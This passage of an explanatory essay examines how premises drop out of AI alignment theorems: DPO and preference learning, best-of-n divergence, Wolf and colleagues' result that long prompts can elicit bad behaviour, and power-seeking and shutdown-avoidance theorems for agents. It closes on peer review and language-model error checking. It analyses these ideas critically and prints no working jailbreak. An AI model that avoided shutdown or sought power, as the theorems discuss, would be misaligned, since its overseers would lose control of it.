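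The one-parameter example exaggerates the problem, and we can't infer from it how badly a network with billions of parameters fits real preferences. Gopalan and colleagues' experiments give some indication. They trained three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each favoured the better of two responses. DPO improved on the starting model in 11 of 12 settings, and AuxDPO, their corrected method, beat DPO in all 12. When they trained the largest model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Their theory predicts an improvement, but AuxDPO also adds an adjustable number for every response in the training data, which could help for other reasons, such as by absorbing mistaken labels.

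Two-stage training has a weak point of its own, since the reward model is a network too and may be unable to express the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins if the Bradley–Terry model holds and both methods have unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
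|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Language model cannot | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win |

The equivalence in the DPO paper is the top left cell. Shi and colleagues checked the other cells with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They compared two-stage training with online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the model's own responses during training. Two-stage training did better when they froze the first half of the language model's layers, and online DPO did better when they trained the whole language model but gave the two-stage method a weak reward model.

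They also list larger studies by other groups that agree with the theory. Some of these favour two-stage training and others favour DPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in the quality of the reward models. This is reasonable, but large models trained on real human judgments probably belong in the bottom right cell, where any outcome is compatible with the theory. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone had first measured the quality of the reward models and used it to predict which method would do better.

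With limited data, the methods can differ even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's is of order d/n. They cite a measurement in which 4% to 8% of the features were enough. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the two expressions differ by a factor of about three, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. In their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO, and the difference was larger with less data.

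### The best-of-n formula

*Best-of-n sampling* needs no training of the language model. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best one. To compare this with other methods, researchers plot the reward against the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, they have often computed the divergence as

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites six papers, the earliest from 2020, that use this as an equality, although it is not one in general.

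The formula comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by reward, and let u be the position of a response in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, measured in the original model's probability. A single sample has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the density nu<sup>n−1</sup>, and the divergence between these two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

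This treats every value of u as a separate response. But a response with probability one half occupies half of the interval, and merging many values of u into one response cannot increase the divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues prove for every n and every prompt.

Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. With n = 4, the worse response survives only if all four samples are the worse one, which has a probability of 1/16. The divergence is

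$$\tfrac{15}{16}\log\frac{15/16}{1/2}+\tfrac{1}{16}\log\frac{1/16}{1/2}\approx 0.46$$

whereas the formula gives log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. As n grows, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because the model cannot do more than always give the better response. The formula keeps growing and reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response is more likely than one in a billion, as may be true of long essays, the error for n = 100 is at most 0.00002, so the formula is nearly exact. They note that a 2022 derivation by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao left implicit the condition that every response is very unlikely. This condition fails for yes-or-no questions. It also fails when a model gives the same short refusal to a dangerous request most of the time, which is common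 in safety work.

The formula still gives a valid upper bound on how far best-of-n diverges from the original model. Comparisons with other methods that use the formula are less reliable, because overstating the divergence makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Papers that found best-of-n competitive may therefore have underrated it.

### Evidence for the algorithms themselves

The case for these premises is that they led to useful algorithms. The derivation of DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model to cancel Z, and DPO is far simpler to run than reinforcement learning. An algorithm can also work when its derivation does not apply. This argument resembles Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions, but it is stronger here than in economics because developers can run the algorithm and check the results.

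Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two-stage training by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for learning from preferences, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

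The equivalence theorem implies that the two methods tie, so it cannot explain these results. In another experiment, which involved writing favourable film reviews, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO must therefore have stopped short of the optimum. DPO's advantage came from being easier to optimise, so it depends on the models, the tasks and how well people tune PPO.

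Wills and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. They treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses people prefer, choosing the one whose probability has risen more relative to the original model. They show that if the loss is within ε of the lowest possible, the accuracy of these predictions is within √(2ε) of the best possible, whatever the preferences are. For an ε of 0.01, that is about 14 percentage points. They add that accurate predictions do not guarantee better responses. The preferred response can become more likely relative to the rejected one while both become less likely, which shifts probability to responses that nobody has compared.

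A more demanding test compares the trained models with the optimum in DPO's derivation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence, using only samples from the original model. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit. DPO stayed well below it, so at least one of the premises fails in practice. PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method, also stayed well below it. Both optimise a reward directly, without DPO's change of variables, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from imperfect optimisation and not from the Bradley–Terry model.

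## How conditions disappear between the theorem and the headline

The papers on steering, elasticity and preference learning state most of their premises, often in a numbered definition or an appendix. Many people never read that far. They see the result in an abstract, on a slide or in another paper's account of earlier work, where it has to fit in one sentence and the words that restrict the theorem are the easiest to cut.

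### The parts of a theorem's scope

A theorem about AI systems may hold only for certain models or certain inputs. It may cover every case or only the mean, and ideal systems or trained ones. It may also stop holding once someone trains the model further. Certain words in an abstract tend to remove each of these restrictions:

| Part of the scope | Word that often removes it | A fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
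| Which models | "inherent" | in models whose outputs have the assumed structure |
| Which inputs | "any" | any input that meets the definitions |
| Every case or the average | "guarantee" | on average, over inputs like those tested |
| Ideal or trained systems | "agents", with no adjective | agents that maximise their reward perfectly |
| Before or after further training | "inevitable", "always" | as long as nobody changes the parameters |

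The meaning of "any" depends on what came before it. In a proof, "any behaviour" means any behaviour that meets the definitions given earlier. An abstract leaves those definitions out, so the same words seem to cover every behaviour there is. "Inherent" has a similar effect. If a weakness follows from an assumption about how a model's outputs are distributed, it is inherent in models that fit the assumption, but researchers still have to find out which models do.

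"Guarantee" suggests no exceptions, but the abstract on steering vectors uses it for a theorem whose main premise is supported only by averages. "Inevitable" and "always" extend a result about one model with fixed parameters to whatever its developers do next. The elasticity paper has a related gap, because its theorem about further training leaves out the order of training.

Authors can use strong words safely if they define them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their limit on alignment "fundamental", but they explain in a footnote that this means a limit for all algorithms, given a fixed reward and a fixed starting model. They also mention that the limit relies on an ideal reward model. A reader can therefore infer that a better starting model might move the limit.

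### A claim about any behaviour

Before deriving the steering guarantee, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) derived a pessimistic result about prompts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, they announced a proof about "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", where "finite" means greater than zero. According to the abstract, for every such behaviour there are prompts that bring it out, with a probability that rises with the length of the prompt. They infer in the abstract that an alignment method is unsafe against hostile prompts if it makes a bad behaviour rare without eliminating it.

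The theorem covers much less than this. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. They then assume that the probability of any text x under the model is a weighted average of its probabilities under two others:

$$P(x)=\alpha\,P_-(x)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(x)$$

P<sub>−</sub> is a badly behaved component, P<sub>+</sub> is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one, which can be tiny but not zero. The bad component's mean score must be at or below some negative number γ after *every* possible prompt. Its next sentence must also stay distinguishable from the good component's, with an average KL divergence above some number β, however long the text already is.

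Under these premises, for any ε greater than zero, some prompt brings the whole model's mean score below γ + ε. The later version of the paper gives the length of this prompt, in sentences, as

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

The proof uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Once the model has read a text x, the weight of the bad component is no longer α. It is

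$$\frac{\alpha\,P_-(x)}{\alpha\,P_-(x)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(x)}$$

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight α of one in a million, and each sentence the model reads is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After six sentences the two components have about equal weight, and after nine the bad one has a thousand times the weight of the good one. The model then behaves almost exactly like the bad component, which by assumption behaves badly whatever it has read. Reducing α to one in a billion would only add three sentences.

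If a model's distribution over texts is a mixture of this kind, Bayesian updating follows from the definition of conditional probability, whatever goes on inside the network. But the theorem also needs the mixture to contain a component that is bad after every prompt, and it is uncertain whether a real model has one. A reader could not infer this requirement from the words "finite probability".

### A failed counterexample and a better one

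Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, publicly objected that the abstract's claim "clearly can't be true in full generality" and wished the abstract had hinted at the assumptions. He also offered what he took to be a counterexample to the theorem itself. He imagined a model that writes A 80% of the time and otherwise writes C if there is no prompt and B if there is one. Only C counts as bad, so no prompt can make the model behave badly most of the time.

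Shah had split the model into a good component that always writes A and a bad one that does the rest. The counterexample failed because the definition requires the bad component to be bad after every prompt, and Shah's is bad only when there is no prompt. When a commenter pointed this out, Shah agreed that he had misread the definition, mistaking a condition on the component's highest score for one on its lowest. He added a note to his original comment saying that this part was wrong.

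His model does refute the sentence in the abstract, though, if that sentence is taken literally. Without a prompt, C has a probability of 20%, which is finite, and every prompt reduces it to zero. His model does not refute the theorem, because the theorem includes a condition that the abstract left out.

Shah still did not find the theorem compelling, and he did not feel that he had learned anything from it. He wrote that, read correctly, it assumes that bad outputs are always possible and that a text can always provide evidence for them, and concludes that enough evidence makes them probable.

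A commenter then argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture premise. The commenter's example was a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence with some fixed probability each time. This model can always write a bad sentence, and its bad sentences can be easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt changes how likely they are.

This model is not a mixture of the required kind. Suppose each of its sentences independently has a 1% chance of being bad, so that the probability of n bad sentences in a row is 0.01<sup>n</sup>. If the model contained a component with weight α that wrote only bad sentences, that probability would be at least α for every n. But 0.01<sup>n</sup> eventually falls below any positive number, so α must be zero. The premise therefore requires a positive probability that bad behaviour, once begun, goes on for ever, not just a positive probability that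 it occurs.

Real models can read only a limited amount of text, so a suitable α above zero exists, but it may be too small to matter. If the model that ignores its prompt has room for 100 sentences, its α is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, and the formula gives a prompt of slightly more than 100 sentences, which does not fit.

The commenter mentioned two other kinds of model that break the premise: one that can disregard some sentences of its prompt, and one that can switch characters partway through a text. Suppose a model that has started writing as a villain has a 10% chance of returning to normal at each new sentence. No prompt can then make the next sentence villainous with a probability above 90%. The theorem does not apply to this model, but its developer would still have reason to worry, because that probability could be as high as 90%.

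The commenter also saw some value in the paper. People who discuss the "Waluigi effect", the idea that a model trained to play a well-behaved character can slip into playing its opposite, often talk as if the model infers from the text which character is speaking. The commenter called this a substantial assumption but thought the paper correctly formalises what follows from it, even if the result is basic and unsurprising.

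### How the later version states the premise

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they now place the proof "within the limits of this framework" without stating those limits. In the original discussion, they claimed that a hostile prompt or conversation can reverse "any realistic alignment process". They now add "on frozen LLMs", meaning models whose parameters and activations nobody alters during use.

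The mathematics also changed. The first version required the two components to be distinguishable after every possible prompt. The main theorem now requires this only on average, over texts that the bad component would write. This is an improvement because the conclusion still follows from the weaker condition. The theorem still requires the bad component to be bad after every prompt.

The argument for the mixture is in an appendix. Its premise is that a language model reproduces the statistics of its training text, which comes from many sources, some of them toxic. The conclusion is that the model is a mixture of those sources, which one can group into a bad component and a good one.

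The argument that a model is a mixture of its text sources is reasonable, but it does not supply the component that the theorem needs, one whose next sentence is bad on average after every possible text. An abusive web forum also contains recipes and football results, so its next sentence after some texts is not bad on average. The argument also fits pretraining better than later training, because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for its responses and does not fit it to a body of text. The theorem is mainly meant for models that have had this later training, and nobody has shown that such training only changes the weights of the original sources.

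In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues write that the model's distribution "is assumed to be" a mixture of its data sources. On the slide of main findings, they omit this condition and write that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt".

### The evidence for a bad component

The first version left for future work whether the assumptions are plausible for actual language models. The 2024 version offers some evidence, beginning with an experiment showing that LLaMA models' internal representations of positive and negative statements form separate clusters. This shows that the models distinguish the two kinds of text, but a model could do that without any tendency to write the negative kind indefinitely.

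Wolf and colleagues also estimated β by comparing Llama 2 13B Chat with a copy that they had fine-tuned to behave badly on the agreeableness trait. They found a divergence of at least about 20 per sentence. They acknowledge that the two models are stand-ins, because "there is no natural way" to extract the true components from a model. But two separately trained models with opposite habits will generally have a large divergence, whether or not the original model contains the bad one.

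Their estimate of α has a similar weakness. They measured the divergence between the badly behaved copy and the chat model, and used its value at the start of a text to suggest that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they studied. In a mixture, P(x) is never less than αP<sub>−</sub>(x), so this divergence cannot exceed log(1/α). A measured value of 18 therefore implies that α is at most about one in 66 million. The measurement sets no lower limit, so α could be zero, in which case the theorem does not apply.

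The divergence between the two models fell as the prompts got longer. Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first three sentences, using a formula that they note is only an upper bound. A true mixture need not follow that line. Suppose log(1/α) is 30 and every sentence is e<sup>10</sup> times as likely under the bad component. The line then falls from 30 to 20, 10 and 0, while the actual divergence for the next sentence would be 10, 10, 9.3 and 0.7, a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The measured curve is an average over ten texts, and averaging drops that come at different points could produce a slope. The decline is therefore compatible with the premise but not strong evidence for it.

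The direct results are more persuasive. With longer prompts, the chat model behaved worse on both traits tested, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the number of sentences needed was close to the estimate. This supports a claim about one model and two behaviours. Wolf and colleagues also point out that people have found many other prompts that get past the safety training of chat models. These observations give developers good reason to expect such weaknesses in a model with fixed parameters, and the theorem offers a possible explanation for what was observed.

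Wolf and colleagues conclude that the results show the importance of methods that control a model while it runs, such as steering. They thus answer their own impossibility theorem with their later guarantee for steering, and each depends on a premise about a clean separation between good and bad outputs.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

When people summarize the power-seeking theorems, the condition they are most likely to leave out is that the theorems apply only to ideal systems. Several writers have argued that highly intelligent AI agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. This is a case of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this tendency to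 seek power.

The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. Under an *optimal* policy, the agent collects the most reward possible, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then settle permanently in one of three other states. Only the reward of the final state counts. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other state makes it best to keep running. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is optimal a quarter of the time.

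Turner and colleagues generalise this argument from symmetry. They also define the power of a state s, with discount factor γ, as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

where V*<sub>R</sub> is the most reward an agent can collect from s under the reward function R, and the mean is over reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½. The state from which the agent can choose among three final states has a power of ¾, the expected highest of three random numbers.

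The abstract keeps most of the conditions, including optimal policies, "most reward functions" and environments with certain symmetries. "Most" refers to possible reward functions, but developers choose particular ones for a purpose. Turner and colleagues note that their measure of power depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, if the agent gets reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the greatest power.

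Another result in the paper limits how much power an agent can gain from a step it can immediately undo. If an agent can move between two states in a single step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so such a step gains it almost no power by this measure. In a public discussion, one critic complained that the paper had not reasonably explained limits of this sort.

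The introduction calls optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents and leaves the step to "learned, real-world policies" to future work. A reader who accepts the formalisation and forgets that this step is still missing will take the theorem to be about trained systems. But training produces whichever policy the procedure happens to reach, which can be far from optimal even if the network is very capable.

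Turner has corrected the wording of his power-seeking work more than once. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he writes that an informal summary, that agents seek states that give them more control over the future, "isn't quite what my current results show". He also calls one of the relationships he had proved "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable. He softened the language of the earlier post, and later called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

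### Replacing optimality with a weaker premise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They instead assume *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing some parameter of the decision procedure, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others.

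The argument about swapping rewards requires only that every parameter setting that leads to shutdown has three counterparts that lead elsewhere. Most of these settings then lead elsewhere, however badly the agent plans. Turner wrote that, unlike the first paper, this one had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. Its result is still about the number of parameter settings, so predicting what a particular system will do requires a reason to think its developers' choice of settings is typical.

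Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, summarise the earlier work as showing that "most reward functions incentivize reinforcement learning agents to take power-seeking actions". This summary omits the word "optimal", which is fair to Turner and Tadepalli but not to the first paper. Krakovna and Kramar do state that their own result is conditional, arguing from the training process that power-seeking incentives are still likely for trained agents "under some assumptions".

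Krakovna and Kramar start from the premise that training rewards do not settle what an agent will pursue in new situations, since many reward functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. They assume that the agent has learned one of these functions, and consider a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. They show that one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly, without changing any reward in the training data. The agent can collect a reward many times in that state but only once by shutting down, so after the swap it avoids shutdown.

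The argument that an agent will avoid shutdown works only if the discount factor is high enough. Suppose the agent could shut down now for a single reward of 1, or reach another state ten steps later and collect 1 at every step from then on. Carrying on is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.84, so a less patient agent would shut down. The theorem cannot establish the more basic premise that a trained network pursues a reward function at all.

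*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues informally for three separate claims: that many goals give an incentive to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The original theorem supports only the first claim, and only for ideal agents. Krakovna and Kramar's result helps connect goals with training, but it does not show how much power a real system could get.

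The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case that AI may disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to other defences of the thesis. The example with four states falls well short of the strong version, because an agent that prefers three options to none has a reason to stay switched on but might have no reason to take anything from anybody.

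*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that results which need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give it only limited support. Even if the idea is true, it may predict little, because in many situations no available option gives clearly more power than the others. According to the paper, such results are likely to be more predictive if future agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

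## What peer review and automated checking catch and miss

Several of the papers in the earlier sections went through peer review, and the elasticity paper won its award even though its proof omits the term that determines the sign of the result. Reviewers are mostly unpaid and have a few weeks. That may be enough time to find a broken step in a proof, but they might have to run their own experiments to find out whether a premise is true of trained models.

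### What authors declare

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to submit a completed checklist with every paper. For each theoretical result, they must state whether the paper provides "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". The invented paper's team could truthfully answer yes, since Assumption 1 is stated and the repaired proof is correct.

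The NeurIPS checklist covers whether an assumption holds for real models under a different heading, limitations. Under the guidelines for that heading, authors should point out strong assumptions, such as independence, and consider how these might fail in practice. Under a third heading, claims, authors should state important assumptions in the abstract or introduction. Full answers under all three headings would expose many of the problems described in the earlier sections. But authors write the answers themselves, and NeurIPS only invites reviewers to use the checklist.

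In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make a model safer without making it less capable. They find the directions of parameter change that affect the model's loss on a few general datasets, and remove those directions from each safety update. They prove that the remaining update is the steepest safety improvement that leaves the general losses unchanged "to first order", which leaves out effects that shrink with the square of the step size.

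In the paper's checklist, the answer to the theory question repeats the question as a statement, and the answer on limitations says that the discussion section covers them. A reader couldn't learn from either answer that the theorem is about one small step, or that it treats the loss on a few datasets as a stand-in for general ability. The body of the paper is more careful and disclaims any "global guarantee of safety or capability preservation". The most useful checklist answer is "no" to the question of whether the experiments have error bars. The paper's method raises the average gain on one model from 33.98% to 42.74%, and a reader can learn from the checklist that this difference has no stated uncertainty.

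Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more forthcoming. They study developers who keep retraining a reward model on the language model's latest responses. The language model then influences its own future rewards, and standard training ignores this. Let θ be the language model's parameters and φ* the reward-model parameters that minimise the retraining loss L. To measure the influence, the proof needs the rate at which φ* moves when θ changes, which is

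$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

The matrix in brackets describes how the loss curves around its minimum, and it has an inverse only if no direction is flat. Gauthier and colleagues make the stronger assumption that, for every θ, the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Neural networks generally fail this condition, just as they fail the weaker one in the theorem about Adam. The function (φ² − 1)² + θφ, for example, has two valleys, near φ = 1 and φ = −1. As θ rises through zero, the lowest point jumps from the first valley to the second, so the rate in the formula does not exist at θ = 0. Developers who retrain from the previous parameters would probably stay in one valley, where the formula may still hold even though the loss is not strongly convex.

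Gauthier and colleagues list strong convexity under limitations in the checklist, but under theory they write only that they state all assumptions clearly. They state this assumption in the body of the paper and call it "more crucial" than their other two. They don't mention it in the abstract or introduction, yet they still answer yes to the checklist's question about claims.

### What reviewers have to judge

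NeurIPS (2026) makes correctness the primary criterion for papers submitted as theory, but does not expect reviewers to verify every line. It tells them to weigh assumptions "against the novelty of the result and standard norms of the existing literature", and not to penalise a paper for having no experiments.

Judging assumptions by the norms of the literature is sensible for a theorem about, say, how many examples an idealised learner needs, but it works badly for a premise about trained networks or human annotators. Most papers on preference learning assume the Bradley–Terry model, so a reviewer who follows those norms has no reason to object to it. A theorem's novelty is no evidence for its premises either. Authors also choose whether to submit under theory, and reviewers cannot change that choice.

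It is unclear whether reviewers have to read the proofs. The main text is limited to nine pages, so long proofs go in an appendix. According to the handbook, reviewers need not read "the supplementary material". That term may cover only the separate file of code and data, but the checklist also uses it for a place where authors can put proofs.

ICML (2026), another large conference, comes closer to the philosophers' idea of soundness. Its reviewers rate a paper's soundness from 1 to 4, and ICML rightly asks them to consider whether the proofs are "correct and based on reasonable assumptions". But a single rating covers the proofs, the assumptions and the quality of the experiments, and "reasonable" is vague, since an idealisation can be reasonable but false.

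ICML's reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers who choose level 5 declare that they checked the mathematics carefully, while those who choose levels 1, 2 or 3 declare that they did not. The description of level 4 does not specify either. A reviewer who is "fairly confident" that a paper deserves acceptance may not have followed the proof.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the most suitable rule. Its *Acceptance Criteria* give the most weight to whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a submission's claims, and reviewers must answer yes or no and explain why. If the evidence falls short, the authors can add more or narrow their claims. A reviewer of the invented paper could then accept Theorem 1 as it stands and ask the team to replace "we prove that a high enough setting makes language models safe" with a conditional sentence, which would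 not require training a fourth model. Since TMLR does not require novelty or impact, the narrower claim should not prevent publication. Reviewers still have to notice that a proof about an assumed curve is not evidence about models the team has not trained.

### Objections that came later

When reviewers miss a bad premise, other researchers sometimes find it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues collect examples in *Position*, a 2025 paper on how machine-learning conferences should correct errors. A different paper, on human feedback, has the same short title.

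"Privacy for Free: How does Dataset Condensation Help Privacy?" won an outstanding-paper award at ICML in 2022. It claimed that condensing a dataset before training on it could protect the privacy of the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that, in statistical tests, the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. They also pointed out that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the theorem, which is like proving that a model is safe at setting 25 by assuming that it is safe at every setting. Such a proof is valid, but its assumption already includes the conclusion. Reviewers could have found this flaw without any data.

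Another example is *model collapse*. Several well-known papers, including one in *Nature*, predicted that generative models would quickly get worse as they trained on the output of earlier models. Their calculations assume that each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

A toy version shows how much depends on this. Suppose a "model" is just a mean and a variance fitted to 100 numbers, and that it then generates 100 new numbers for its successor. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low. If each generation sees only the latest 100 numbers, these losses compound, and after t generations the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

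$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t$$

This is 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500, by which time the model produces almost the same number every time. If each generation instead trains on all the earlier numbers as well, the share is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{100\,s^2}\right)$$

which never falls below 98%. Both calculations are correct. Which of them is the better guide to real models depends on what data developers will use, and no amount of checking the algebra will settle that. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the first premise to discarding the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. They report little or no degradation when models train on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data. Some of them also wrote the papers that made this criticism, so they are not neutral.

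Schaeffer has also objected to a paper before publication. He commented publicly on OpenReview, the website where many conferences run their reviewing, that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, rejected it, but the conference overruled that decision and selected the paper for a spotlight. This account comes from the critics, who concede that such stories probably have another side.

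These cases don't show how often such assumptions are caught or missed, because they are known only because somebody objected in public. Counting objections in published reviews would not show this either. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but publish those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so when a reviewer gets a paper rejected by showing that its premise is false, the exchange usually stays private. The public record therefore over-represents objections that the authors answered or that the area chair did not find decisive.

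### Experiments on readers and reviewers

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss a flaw by planting it themselves. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper about a migraine drug, full of deliberate errors, to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. About 200 reviewed it, and 68% of those did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites other controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended acceptance.

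In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether mathematics itself impresses readers. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He had added a sentence to one abstract containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly. But he did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, so it may not apply to most reviewers of alignment papers.

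A meaningless equation and an unsupported premise are different flaws. The equations in the steering and elasticity papers are meaningful, and a reader with good mathematical training may spend all the available time on the derivation and none on the premises.

### Counting mistakes with language models

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it considered false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average rose over time at all three venues, and at NeurIPS it went from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

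To see how many of these were real, the researchers themselves examined all 316 mistakes flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If these rates hold generally, the average paper has about 3.9 real mistakes among those flagged and perhaps 6.5 in total. This estimate is rough because all 60 papers came from the group with at least one mistake that looked serious, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

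The checker classed 54.0% of the mistakes as mathematical, a category that includes typos in formulas as well as invalid proofs. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes of all kinds to be substantive, meaning that they might change a result or mislead a typical reader. In one mathematical example, a 2021 paper on neural networks that read graphs claimed to prove that different graphs always get different summaries. According to the checker, the summary depends only on a collection of values from certain nodes, so two equal summaries do not show that the nodes are the same.

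Bianchi and colleagues restricted the search to objective mistakes, which have a clear right answer, and told the models not to comment on matters such as the choice of experiments. An unsupported premise is usually not a mistake in this sense. The gap in the first version of the invented Theorem 1 would count as a mistake. The repaired version would pass, although the team in that example would still have data from only three models and eleven settings.

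The checker once used information from outside the paper it was reading. A 2018 paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, and the checker flagged this as an error, giving the correct figure as about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the figure in training. A language model could likewise flag a premise that contradicts published measurements, but if nobody has tested the premise, there are no measurements for it to have learned.

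### Benchmarks with planted errors

Xi and colleagues built a harder test. They had language models rewrite passages of papers accepted at ICML 2025 so that a key claim no longer held, which gave them 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five other runs of leading models then had to point to the passage, with several guesses allowed:

| Model | Found within 3 guesses | Found within 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
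| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

All five models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures are probably too low for today's tools. The figures are still a reason for caution about the 60% that Bianchi and colleagues measured, which came from a mixture of easy and difficult mistakes.

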